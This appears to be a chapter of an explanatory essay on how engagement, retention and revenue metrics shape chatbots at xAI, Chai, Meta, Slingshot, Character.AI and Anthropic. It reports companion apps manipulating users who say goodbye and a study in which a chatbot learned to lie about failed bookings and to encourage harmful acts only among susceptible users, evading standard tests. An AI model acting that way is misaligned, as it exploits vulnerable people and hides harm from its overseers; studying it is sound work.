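Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI for two years, resigned as the advertising test began and explained why in The New York Times. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself, and she expected the first advertisements to follow the rules. But she worried that a company that depends on advertising has a growing incentive to break its rules, as she believed Facebook had done. She also pointed out that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts because they thought it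 had no ulterior motive.

Her argument about incentives holds even if OpenAI keeps every promise it made about the advertisements themselves. A chatbot can give an honest answer, free of any advertiser's influence, and still end it by proposing three more things to talk about. Suppose a free conversation costs one cent to answer. Without advertising, each extra conversation loses the company a cent, so OpenAI has some reason to be glad when a user closes the app. If an advertisement earns three cents, the same conversation makes a profit of two, and the computing bill no longer discourages long and frequent use. Friar already describes adoption as driving revenue, which then pays for more computing and better models.

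## Chatbots built to prolong conversation: xAI, Chai and Character.AI

OpenAI argues that people may spend less time in ChatGPT when it works well. That argument is harder to make for a chatbot that plays a friend, a lover or a film character, because people open these apps to talk. Several companies have treated longer conversations as a sign of a better companion, and some have trained their chatbots to prolong them.

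### From user seconds to user active seconds

Elon Musk adopted a time metric at X, formerly Twitter, before he promoted one at his AI company, xAI. In January 2024 he posted a graph of the total seconds people spent on X, with a seven-day average of 360.7 billion. If that is a daily figure, it is about 100 million hours, a tenth of the daily viewing time YouTube had reached in 2016.

Robison (2024), in *Elon Musk’s new ‘user seconds’ metric is another curious chapter*, quotes Musk's claim that seconds spent in the phone apps were the "hardest to game". Her source at X reasoned that a bot counts as a daily active user for as long as it stays logged in. Measuring seconds also distinguishes a two-second visit from a two-hour one, which counting daily active users does not. But other social networks did not publish such a figure, so nobody could compare X with them. Robison also noted that the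 average time per person would rise if casual users left and heavy users stayed. Her source said that usage had been mostly flat in 2023.

Musk left his government post in May 2025 and became a constant presence at xAI, sometimes sleeping in the office. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that in meeting after meeting he championed "user active seconds", a detailed measure of how long people spent conversing with xAI's chatbot, Grok. Two people described this to the reporters, whose questions Musk and xAI did not answer. The sources did not mention a numerical target or a bonus tied to the metric, but employees hardly need a written target when the owner repeatedly promotes a metric in meetings.

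Weeks after Musk's arrival, xAI released Ani, an anime-style companion. The Post obtained Ani's instructions from the source code of Grok's website. xAI told Ani to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and to be possessive and "EXTREMELY JEALOUS". It told its other companions to create a connection that would leave people "breathless and wanting more right now", and suggested that they "toss in a fun question or a random story" if the conversation stalled.

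Romance may well be an effective way to prolong conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses the chats of heavy chatbot users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few months. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as it did after other messages. This is only a correlation, and people who already intend to chat for a long time may also be more inclined to flirt.

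For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, according to two of the Post's sources, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. By that spring, people were asking Grok to "undress" photographs of real women, and a June post on X that drew attention to the practice got more than 27 million views. In December xAI merged its image-editing tools into X, which let anyone with an account make such pictures, and the pictures spread much faster and more widely. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

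The research firm Sensor Tower found that Grok's average daily downloads were 72 per cent higher in the first 19 days of January 2026 than in the same days of December. The Post counted this as a success for Musk's push. But the scandal was in the news throughout those weeks, and a download shows only that someone wanted to try the app, so the figure is little evidence that the companions, or the attention to user active seconds, made Grok more popular.

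### Musk's other aims

Musk had his own reasons for taking Grok in this direction. He founded xAI to build a "maximally truth-seeking" rival to chatbots he considered "woke", marketed Grok as edgy, and has a long record of sexual jokes in business, including in the names of Tesla's cars. Ashley St. Clair, who is in a custody dispute with him over their son, told the Post that he would message xAI's engineers asking them to make Grok more "based", a slang term of approval for defying polite opinion.

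The order of events also weakens the link between the metric, user active seconds, and the sexual content. xAI asked staff to sign a waiver about working with sexual material weeks before Musk left the government, and according to the Post, he campaigned for the metric after he left.

The metric best explains the advice to fill a silence with a question or a story, which has no obvious purpose except to keep someone talking. It explains the image tool much less well, because a person who asks for a picture and posts it on X spends very little time in conversation. Musk's dislike of restrictions and wish for attention explain that tool better. Ani's jealousy could come from either the metric or Musk's motives. Employees told the Post that they trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations, but did not say that xAI used time spent as a training signal.

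### Chai's experiment

Chai Research had already done something close to that, and it published the results. Its app lets people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, assumed that people who found a chatbot's replies captivating would talk for longer and return more often. Paying reviewers to rank tens of thousands of replies would have been slow and expensive, so they used what Chai's users did as a free substitute. Their method had four steps:

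1. Collect 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. For each one, record how many more messages the user sent and whether the user pressed the button that asks for a different reply.
2. Label the replies. Under the rule that worked best, a reply was engaging if the user sent at least two more messages. In a conversation with ten replies, this makes the first eight engaging and the last two not.
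3. Train a reward model, in this case a small language model, to predict the label from a reply and the conversation before it.
4. Each time a user writes, have the chatbot draft four replies, score them with the reward model, and show the user only the one with the highest score.

The chatbot still generated the same mixture of replies, and the reward model selected which ones people saw. YouTube's recommender selected videos in a similar way, but only from those creators had already uploaded, while Chai's system could generate new candidates for each person at each moment.

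A slight improvement in each reply can lengthen a conversation considerably. If every reply has a 5 per cent chance of being the last one the user reads, the average conversation has 20 replies (1 / 0.05). If the reward model lowers that chance to 4 per cent, the average rises by a quarter, to 25, although nobody reading a single reply would notice the difference.

In live A/B tests, adding a reward model trained on 12 million examples to a chatbot made conversations 51 per cent longer. To test retention, Irvine and colleagues then gave groups of new users one of three reward models or none, and counted how many were still using the app 30 days later. The table shows each group's improvement over the group with no reward model.

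| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention after 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most was the worst of the three at bringing users back. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points, so the gap between 24.7 and 30.3 may be chance, but the gap between 12.1 and 24.7 is probably real. One likely reason is that a user who asks for a different reply is annoyed but still in the conversation, so a reward model that predicts only whether she will continue does not penalize the reply that annoyed her.

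*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports that people who had very long sessions with Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, had fewer sessions overall, and that the people who came back most often had shorter ones. Long conversations may wear people out, or different people may just prefer different patterns of use. Chai's experiment is better evidence because it assigned people to groups at random. In that experiment, selecting for longer conversations did not drive users away, but selecting against annoying replies kept more of them.

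Chai continued to pursue longer conversations. Its 2023 paper had called retention the overall metric that companies often aim to optimise. Its next paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), cautioned that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest", and defined engagement as the average time each visiting user spent.

The retention test and the tests of conversation length did not measure whether people felt better for talking longer, or whether they had meant to. Users rated some replies, but 84 per cent of the ratings were the maximum four stars, and a reward model trained to pick out four-star replies barely changed the length of conversations. Irvine and colleagues also did not analyse what the selected replies had in common. Their reward model may have learned to give high scores to wit, flattery, sex or cliffhangers.

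The retention figures are relative increases, so they may sound larger than they are. If 5 per cent of newcomers normally stayed for 30 days, a 30 per cent increase would bring that to 6.5 per cent. The published text also has an "X" where several numbers should be, so its smaller results deserve some caution. The main finding is more secure because it comes from large randomised groups and the researchers replicated the gain in conversation length in many separate tests.

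### Meta's engaging characters

Meta has since done similar work on a much larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how the company spent more than a year improving the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers defined their goal as improving the breadth and depth of users' engagement. Breadth is the average share of the test period in which a person was active. Depth is the average amount of engagement among people who used the characters at all.

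Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta tested eight new versions on the public for a week each. Seven raised engagement, by up to 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth. Part of the gain came from letting the model decide when to send images nobody had asked for. The version that introduced this feature raised breadth by 2.1 per cent, though it also included other changes.

Zuckerberg has testified that Meta stopped giving teams goals for time spent in about 2017. The work on characters by Nie and colleagues shows that a Meta team could still have engagement as its stated goal seven years later. This does not directly contradict his testimony, because they do not specify whether depth means minutes, messages or something else.

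Meta's team was more careful than Chai about training on users' behaviour. Its main reward model predicted which of two replies trained reviewers would find more engaging. The team also built models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. It did not use these directly as rewards, partly because people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them and wishing them good night. A model trained on those ratings learns to flatter, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update. Meta still used the predictions to help choose replies for its models to imitate.

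The twelfth version showed that even the main reward model could mislead. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored that version's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7 per cent of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65 per cent, but on prompts from Meta's own testers it did so only 43.7 per cent of the time. When the public tried the new version, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9 per cent. It also used many more emojis. Training had optimised the model for the reward model's scores instead of for users, and the team has since treated any result above 65 per cent as a warning.

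That rule protects Meta against a reward model that has stopped predicting engagement, but it would not detect a chatbot that raised engagement in ways people came to regret. The team did check each version for safety and tracked faults such as preaching, needless refusals and departures from a character's instructions, which became much rarer. Its published metrics do not cover loneliness, sleep or how people later felt about the time they had spent chatting.

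By the time the work came out, two of its authors had moved to OpenAI and one to xAI.

### A mental health chatbot that aims for return visits

Slingshot AI makes Ash, a chatbot for mental health support, where choosing a poor proxy could do more harm than in entertainment. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes eight rounds of work on Ash's instructions. In each round, an AI system studied recent conversations and proposed changes. The company then ran A/B tests on users for about two days and kept the version that brought the most people back the next day. The winners' results add up to a 29.4 per cent rise in next-day retention, but the researchers put the gain at 13.2 per cent after correcting for the winners' luck.

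Slingshot's researchers could have used the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, but people tire of questionnaires and drop out, whereas servers log return visits automatically. Bing and Netflix chose their metrics for much the same reason. The researchers point to evidence that people who use Ash more improve more on the PHQ-9. But people who feel better may find it easier to keep using Ash, and a good therapist hopes that patients will eventually stop coming.

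Before comparing retention, Slingshot rejects any version that does worse on its tests for safety or sycophancy. A later simulation in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the sycophancy test is essential. A program chose among candidate replies by predicting what the user would do next. One version scored replies on 26 kinds of behaviour, including gaining an insight, expressing appreciation and leaving the conversation. Another scored them only on whether the user would agree with the chatbot, and it achieved 95 per cent of the first version's gain in predicted retention.

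Selecting replies for this kind of rapport also made the simulated users write shorter messages. They mentioned distress less often, which could look like recovery in the metrics, but the researchers concluded that the users were only disclosing less. One program played the users and another predicted whether they would return, so the exact percentages may not hold for real people. The company reports that its full mixture raised both retention and signs of therapeutic progress in a live test. If so, a company can improve both, but only if it measures more than retention.

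### When the user says goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a companion app before they leave, which gives the app an unusual opportunity to prolong the visit. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports farewells in 23 per cent of conversations on Cleverbot, an old chatbot, and in about 12 per cent on two newer ones. Farewells were more common in longer conversations.

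The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six popular apps. Two people judged whether each reply to the goodbye tried to manipulate the user into staying. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of the replies did.

| App | Share of manipulative replies |
| --- | --- |
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
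| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | none |

Flourish, a wellness app run by a company with a legal duty to serve the public as well as its owners, shows that companions do not have to behave this way. Chai, which had published a method for prolonging conversations, did better than the other four entertainment and friendship apps, which suggests that training for engagement does not necessarily produce such replies. De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether the behaviour came from training or developers' instructions, or was accidental.

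They then tested whether the replies keep people talking. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could then leave or go on talking. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to give up an app that sent it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further time | Further messages | Intention to quit |
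| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it did not get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people talking longer, but not because they were enjoying themselves. The hint kept them talking by making them curious, and it worked as well after 5 minutes as after 15. Some of the other replies made people angry enough to answer back. In a sample of conversations that continued, three-quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. One person offered to return after eight that evening, although the chatbot had just pretended to hold them by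 force. A metric like user active seconds would count all of this time as conversation.

Pleading and grabbing made people much more inclined to quit and to complain to others, but the hint, which was by far the most effective reply, did not. A company that A/B tested its goodbyes and tracked both time and complaints would probably drop the pleading and grabbing and keep the hint. However, these are reactions to a single message, and a hint that makes someone curious once may become tiresome when repeated.

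### Learning which users will reward bad advice

In that experiment, everyone who got a given goodbye got the same words. A trained chatbot can adjust its behaviour to each person. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what that might lead to. The paper cites Chai's work as an example of a company already learning from its users' behaviour.

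The researchers started with a small Llama model that Meta had trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users. The simulated users gave some replies a thumbs-up and others a thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot to make the approved replies more likely, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

At first, the researchers set up all the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. Users tempted by drugs or theft approved when the chatbot encouraged them, and users booking a flight approved when it falsely told them that the booking had gone through. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage the first group and lie to the second, which is not very surprising given this setup.

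In the more important test, only 2 per cent of users in the therapy conversations rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest rewarded sensible advice. The chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2 per cent and sensible advice to almost everyone else, using the background information in each conversation to tell them apart. In the main experiment, this information hinted that the susceptible users were gullible or dependent, which made them easier to identify, but the result held when the researchers removed the hint.

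Such behaviour would be hard to catch. If a chatbot encourages all of the susceptible 2 per cent of users and nobody else, a reviewer who reads 100 conversations at random should expect to find two bad ones, and has a 13 per cent chance of finding none (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not catch it either, because the chatbot trained with users of whom 2 per cent were susceptible scored about the same as the original model.

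Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to change its harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the booking assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk people out of booking.

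Real users are less consistent than these simulated ones, and a company with thousands of competing signals might never reward a chatbot so clearly for how it treats one small group. Later work partly supports the argument. Meta found that real users' ratings favour flattery, and Slingshot found in a simulation that seeking agreement is an efficient way to raise predicted retention. Neither team tested the most worrying finding, that a chatbot would single out susceptible people.

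### Character.AI

Character.AI had the kind of engagement that these methods are meant to produce. Two former Google engineers founded it in 2021, and its users made millions of characters to talk to. When investors led by Andreessen Horowitz valued it at $1 billion in 2023, the company said its active users spent about two hours a day on the service.

De Freitas and colleagues describe companion apps in general as having long sessions, comparable to those of games, but losing many users in the long run. Character.AI also had the same problem as OpenAI: long sessions with people who pay nothing use up expensive computing power.

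Character.AI also faced lawsuits from families who said its chatbots had pushed teenagers towards self-harm and suicide. One concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who had a romantic relationship with one of its characters and died by suicide in 2024. The company barred under-18s from open-ended chats in late 2025 and settled several of the suits in January 2026, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

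Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The winning bidder for the app, the brand and the AI models was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which the investment firm Octave Advisors had set up a few weeks earlier. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) put the bid at over $32 million, and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that $24.7 million of it was cash. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million for some legal claims and a licence to use some of the company's technology and other intellectual property. The sale still needed a judge's approval in December.

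Users had once spent two hours a day on the app. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the sale of their conversations. The attorneys general counted more than 21 million American accounts in the data, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. By that count, the winning bid was about $1.50 per American account.

Before Character.AI went bankrupt, its founders had returned to Google in 2024, it had shut out many of its keenest users, and new laws on companion chatbots were making the business harder. Because of these other troubles, the bankruptcy does not show that engagement is worthless. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to license the company's technology, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process, Proposes to Sell Some Assets to Disney* (2026), and part of that money bought out the early investors. They sold their shares two years before the company failed,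 so its collapse gives investors like them little reason to avoid another company with very high engagement.

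## Labs that sell work: revenue, token use and Anthropic

Anthropic earns its money largely from businesses that use its Claude models to write software and do other office work. A firm that pays for finished work doesn't benefit from a chatbot that keeps its staff talking, so Anthropic seems to lack the incentive that led other companies to prolong conversations. But it can't easily observe whether the work was worth doing, and the things it can measure, such as how much customers spend and how much text its models process, are imperfect proxies for that.

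### Anthropic's position on engagement

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and values it wants Claude to have. Anthropic wrote that Claude should not flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it improves their lives and not out of compulsion. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. But if someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude should also help them find support elsewhere.

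Anthropic uses the constitution in training, which can influence Claude's behaviour more directly than a mission statement could. But like OpenAI's Model Spec, the constitution covers what the model should do, not how managers choose between models. Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic's managers compare return visits when they pick a version to release, as OpenAI's did in April 2025.

In February 2026, Anthropic promised in *Claude is a space to think* to keep advertising out of Claude. It argued that even ads that did not affect Claude's answers would give the company a reason to get people to stay longer and return more often, when the most useful conversation might be a short one. Hitzig made much the same argument when she resigned from OpenAI days later. Anthropic left open the possibility of changing its policy, and said it would explain its reasons if it did. It still had no advertising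 business by October, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

The promise cost Anthropic less than it would have cost OpenAI, which had hundreds of millions of free users to pay for. Anthropic also got some publicity from it by running Super Bowl commercials that mocked advertising in chatbots. Companionship was never a large part of its business either. In 2025, Anthropic analysed Claude conversations and found that people sought emotional support or personal advice in 2.9 per cent of them, and companionship or role-play in under 0.5 per cent.

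### What Anthropic showed investors

Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. On 18 November it priced 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in all (Anthropic, 2026). Facebook gave investors counts of its users, but the best-known figures in Anthropic's filing are about money. The table lists four of them, with one way each could rise without customers getting more for what they pay.

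| Metric | Figure | How it could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run-rate revenue | $81 billion in November 2026 | One unusually busy month raises the figure for a whole year. |
| Customers bringing in at least $100,000 a year | More than 11,900, up from 950 a year earlier | Wasteful use takes a customer over the line as surely as useful work. |
| Net revenue retention | About 900 per cent | A few customers spending far more can hide the loss of many others. |
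| Revenue per dollar of computing cost | $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 | The ratio improves if Anthropic raises prices or does less research. |

Net revenue retention is a different measure from user retention, despite the similar name. Companies usually calculate it by taking the customers they had a year ago and dividing what those customers pay now by what they paid then. If 100 customers each paid $1 last year, and 40 of them leave while the other 60 now pay $15 each, revenue from the group rises from $100 to $900. Net revenue retention is then 900 per cent, although user retention is 60 per cent.

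Anthropic calls revenue per dollar of computing cost "compute efficiency" (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Of the four measures, only this one doesn't reward long answers in themselves. When customers pay by the amount of text, a longer answer raises both revenue and computing costs, so the ratio stays about the same. According to Lorica (2026, *Anthropic's IPO*), the costs include training new models, so Anthropic could improve the ratio for a while by training fewer of them.

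Spending is still better evidence of value than time spent, because people rarely keep paying for a tool that doesn't work. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and have no multi-year commitment (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*), so they can cut back quickly, whereas Facebook's users put up with a lot before its numbers worsened. Some of Anthropic's customers may have cut back in the summer of 2026. Its revenue grew by 144 per cent between the first and second quarters, but by only 47 per cent between the second and third. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links the slowdown to several Claude models that people disliked and an impressive one from OpenAI, but also mentions claims that demand is seasonal.

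Revenue also includes work that Anthropic doesn't want to do. Between 5 and 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service, according to Fried. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Some outside experts think much of it came from rivals querying Claude on a huge scale to train their own models. Blocking these customers reduces Anthropic's revenue.

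The pressure to keep revenue growing comes largely from spending contracts. By the end of October Anthropic had agreed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and about 25 times what it had earned in the previous year (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Much of this spending is fixed even if customers leave. Models no more than six months old produced over 80 per cent of current revenue (Azhar, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*). A lab in this position has less reason than a social network to hold people's attention, but it has a strong reason not to delay releasing a new model.

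Anthropic's shareholders have unusually little power to add to this pressure. Anthropic states on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance their financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and its stated public benefit, which is developing advanced AI responsibly. An independent trust elects most of the board, and a company owned by the founders holds a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the ordinary vote. These arrangements protect managers who want to put safety first, but do not oblige them to do so. Zuckerberg set targets for time spent at Facebook even though he has controlled most of its votes since before it went public.

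There is no public evidence that Anthropic gives its teams targets for these four measures or ties pay to them. Employees who own shares gain when investors like the numbers, but so do those at almost any listed technology company.

### How $70 billion became $50 billion

Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that earned $10 million last month has a run rate of $120 million, regardless of what it earned in the previous eleven months. For a company growing as fast as Anthropic, the figure depends heavily on which period is scaled up.

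| Measure of Anthropic's annual revenue | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Actual revenue, October 2025 to September 2026 | about $35 billion |
| Revenue for July to September 2026, multiplied by four | $68 billion |
| Run rate that Anthropic reported in November 2026 | $81 billion |

The first two rows are derived from revenue figures in Anthropic's filings, and the third comes from *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). If Anthropic multiplied October's revenue by twelve, it earned about $6.75 billion that month, compared with an average of $5.65 billion a month over the previous three. None of these figures is false, but a run rate assumes that current revenue will continue for a year, and customers who pay by usage may have no contract to keep spending. Ehsan notes that Anthropic warned its growth might slow.

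Even so, Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* reports that investors treat annualised revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic as the clearest signal of demand. In September 2026, several news outlets put OpenAI's figure at $70 billion. In October, the Financial Times reported that the figure was close to $50 billion, based on documents OpenAI had shared with its backers.

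The missing $20 billion came from a difference in accounting (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). When a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. If the provider keeps $20, Anthropic would record $100 in revenue and OpenAI would record $80 on a comparable sale, but each would be left with $80. Accounting rules allow both methods, and the choice depends on things like who controls the relationship with the customer.

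Whether revenue includes the share kept by resellers matters more for Anthropic than for a company that sells directly, because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first six months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If those companies kept a fifth of the sales, a hypothetical figure, counting only Anthropic's share would lower its total revenue by about a tenth.

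Investors had wanted to compare the two labs on one scale, so OpenAI's figure was "grossed up" to match Anthropic's method. This is commensuration, and the result depended heavily on the scale. Four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is $68 billion. In the autumn of 2026, that was well ahead of OpenAI's $50 billion before the adjustment, but about level with its $70 billion afterwards. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told Fortune (2026) the previous December that Anthropic would quite likely pass OpenAI in revenue within a year. This was a forecast, but his employees could easily have taken it as a target too.

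The correction did not reduce customers' spending, but shares in AI companies fell when the news came out (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). Meta's shares fell similarly in 2022, after a slight drop in Facebook's daily users and some worse news about its revenue. An executive who has watched this happen will want the next figure to be higher.

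### Paying by the token

Labs bill many business customers by the token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes. They usually charge several times more for a token the model writes than for one it reads. They also bill for the reasoning a model writes before it answers, though the customer may never see all of it.

Spending by customers who build on OpenAI's models grows in proportion to the tokens they use, though Friar wrote that it grows "in direct proportion to outcomes delivered". Friar's statement is true only if every token contributes equally to the outcome. That assumption is much like the one in Amplitude's "attention game", that more time spent meant more satisfaction.

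When a model works as an agent, taking many steps on its own, it can use far more tokens without producing a better result, because it processes the record of earlier steps again at each new one. Suppose two versions of a coding agent fix the same bug. One takes 20 steps, and the other takes a less direct route and needs 40. Each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, 500 of them written by the agent. The lab charges $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, and spends half of that on computing. These prices are invented, and the example leaves out the discount that labs commonly give on text a model has just processed.

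| | Efficient agent | Wandering agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps | 20 | 40 |
| Tokens read | 420,000 | 1,640,000 |
| Tokens written | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Price at token rates | $2.35 | $8.70 |
| Lab's gain if the customer pays by token | $1.18 | $4.35 |
| Lab's gain if the customer has a fixed subscription | −$1.18 | −$4.35 |
| Lab's gain if the customer pays $5 per bug fixed | $3.82 | $0.65 |

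Doubling the number of steps an agent takes almost quadruples the bill, because each step processes the whole record of the steps before it. A lab paid by the token therefore earns more from a worse agent that needs more steps to finish the same task, whereas better agents earn more for a lab paid by subscription or by result.

Heavy use by subscribers costs labs money, whereas YouTube earns more from advertising when people watch more. In January 2025 Altman said that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because people used it more than he had expected. That summer Anthropic announced weekly limits on its subscriptions, and said that one customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of Claude.

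Competition limits the incentive to use more tokens on work billed by the token. A customer who runs the same job on two models can compare the bills, and several cheaper models are available. Anthropic reported in its IPO filing that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40 per cent compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). A company that only wanted to sell more tokens would not have done this or publicised it. Anthropic's revenue may still rise, since customers would spend more than before if they ran over two-thirds more tasks.

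*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same sentence can be split into tokens in several ways, and that customers can't verify which split the model used. A provider paid by the token therefore has an incentive to report a split with more tokens. The paper shows that charging by the character would remove this incentive. It does not accuse any company of acting on it.

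There is also no public evidence that a lab has trained a model to be long-winded to make more money. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues found that much of the improvement from training on human preferences came from making answers longer, because the reward models had learned to favour length. An engineer could therefore produce a wordy model without thinking about revenue. But a company that bills by the token earns more from longer answers, so it won't detect the problem from its accounts.

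Friar expects some pricing to move from tokens to outcomes. The software company Intercom already charges 99 cents each time its customer-service agent, Fin, resolves a customer's question. It counts a question as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for anything more. Some of those who leave have given up, and the same ambiguity made it hard for Bing to interpret fewer searches. A business can detect the difference by checking whether customers call the next day, but it has to collect that information itself.

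### Staff who were told to use more AI

Some large customers have measured how much their staff use AI instead of the results, though measuring results should discourage waste. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that using AI was now a basic expectation and that performance reviews would include questions about it. Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase gave his engineers about a week to start using AI coding tools, and fired some who hadn't and had no good reason.

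These rules were crude, but they only required people to use the tools. Rankings go further by rewarding whoever uses them most. In April 2026 The Information reported that an employee at Meta had built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which ranked the 250 heaviest users of AI among more than 85,000 staff and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Meta's employees had used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Some left agents running for hours to raise their totals. The leaderboard came down within days of the report, and staff were told this was because its data had leaked, not because it had encouraged waste.

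The Financial Times reported in May 2026 that Amazon had a formal target for more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI every week, and was tracking token use on internal leaderboards. Employees told the newspaper that colleagues were giving an in-house agent unnecessary tasks to raise their token use. Amazon had told staff that it would not use the token figures in performance reviews, but some believed managers were watching them anyway.

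This is a clear case of reactivity, and it happened within months, without a bonus. The number of employees who inflated their figures is unknown, and the accounts come from a few anonymous people. Many of the tokens surely went on useful work, and a company that wants its staff to learn a new tool has to get them to try it. But token use measures what engineers consume, so ranking them by it doesn't show who does the most useful work.

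The people who sell AI have encouraged the habit. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips, said in March 2026 that he would be deeply alarmed if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. When a customer that pays by the token inflates its use, the lab's revenue rises, and investors read that revenue as demand. Neither the lab's accounts nor the customer's leaderboard shows whether anyone needed the work done.

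### Counting code

Anthropic also publishes figures on what its own engineers produce with Claude, including the share of new code that Claude writes and the amount of code each engineer contributes. In January 2026 it reported that its teams wrote 70 to 90 per cent of their code with the help of Claude Code, its coding agent. It also said that the number of pull requests (sets of proposed code changes) merged into its programs per engineer per day had risen by 67 per cent as more staff adopted the tool.

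The share of code written by Claude shows who typed it, but not who decided what to build or how much checking the code needed. If an engineer writes 100 lines that settle the design and Claude adds 900 lines of routine tests, Claude's share is 90 per cent. More code per engineer nearly always means that something got built, unlike more hours spent in a repair app, which might mean that people were stuck. But nobody may have needed the new code, and someone will have to maintain it.

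Programmers have known for decades that the amount of code someone writes is a poor measure of their work. In 1982, managers at Apple asked engineers working on the Lisa computer to fill in a weekly form with the number of lines of code they had written. Bill Atkinson had just rewritten part of the graphics software to run almost six times faster with 2,000 fewer lines, so he entered −2,000. According to his colleague Andy Hertzfeld, the managers stopped asking Atkinson to fill in the form after a few more weeks.

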